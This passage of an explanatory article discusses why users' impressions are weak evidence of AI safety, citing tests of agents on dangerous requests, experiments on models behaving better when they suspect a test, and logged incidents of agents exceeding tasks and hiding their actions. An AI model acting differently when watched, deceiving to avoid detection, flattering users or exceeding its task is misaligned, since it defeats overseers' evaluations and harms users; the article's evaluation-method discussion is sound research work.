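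A refusal can be just as misleading. In December 2026 Arena tested 15 open-weight models on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, running each request five times on a computer cut off from the internet. The models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. In 29.5% of cases, a model eventually refused but had already taken some action, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Someone who read only the final message would have counted these cases as good behaviour.

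One refusal also doesn't mean that the model will refuse next time. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, carried out 44.2% of requests on a single run but 68.3% at least once in five runs. Each model ran the same request five times with no human follow-up, so the higher figure reflects more chances to fail. 凤凰网科技 misreads it as resistance weakening when someone keeps asking.

A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. In an experiment described by MATS, a research training programme, researchers told Claude to decide whether its situation was real before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less in the replayed scenario but more often said they were being tested. Their better behaviour may reflect better values, greater suspicion or both.

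### What good impressions rule out and what alarm can start

Good impressions can rule out faults that are frequent, visible and unpopular. If a model insulted people in 1% of conversations, someone who had 300 conversations with it would have a 95% chance of being insulted at least once. If a user with that much experience is satisfied, that is good evidence that the model is rarely rude, at least to people who use it in the same way.

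The same calculation works for hidden faults only if it allows for the ones the user misses. If the user catches one false report in five, 300 sessions without a detected case are compatible with a true rate of about 5%. If the user never checks, the true rate could be anything. Praise for a model's warmth or agreement doesn't rule out flattery either, and the experiments suggest that flattery may have caused the praise.

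One person's alarmed impression can be valuable because the first task is to establish that a fault exists. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to deceive or avoid detection. Like any collection of anecdotes, the list can't show how common such behaviour is, and it leaves out agents that nobody caught. But researchers can look for the same kinds of conduct in larger collections of logs.

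When an agent deletes the wrong folder, an alarmed user still has to find out why. The agent may have misread the folder's name, forgotten an instruction or knowingly ignored one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates ordinary errors from strategic or deceptive actions that help a model reach its goal. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the full log, including the instructions the model could still see when it acted, and should repeat the task several times in a safe copy of the same environment. It is also worth asking the agent to explain itself, but only for ideas to check against the log.
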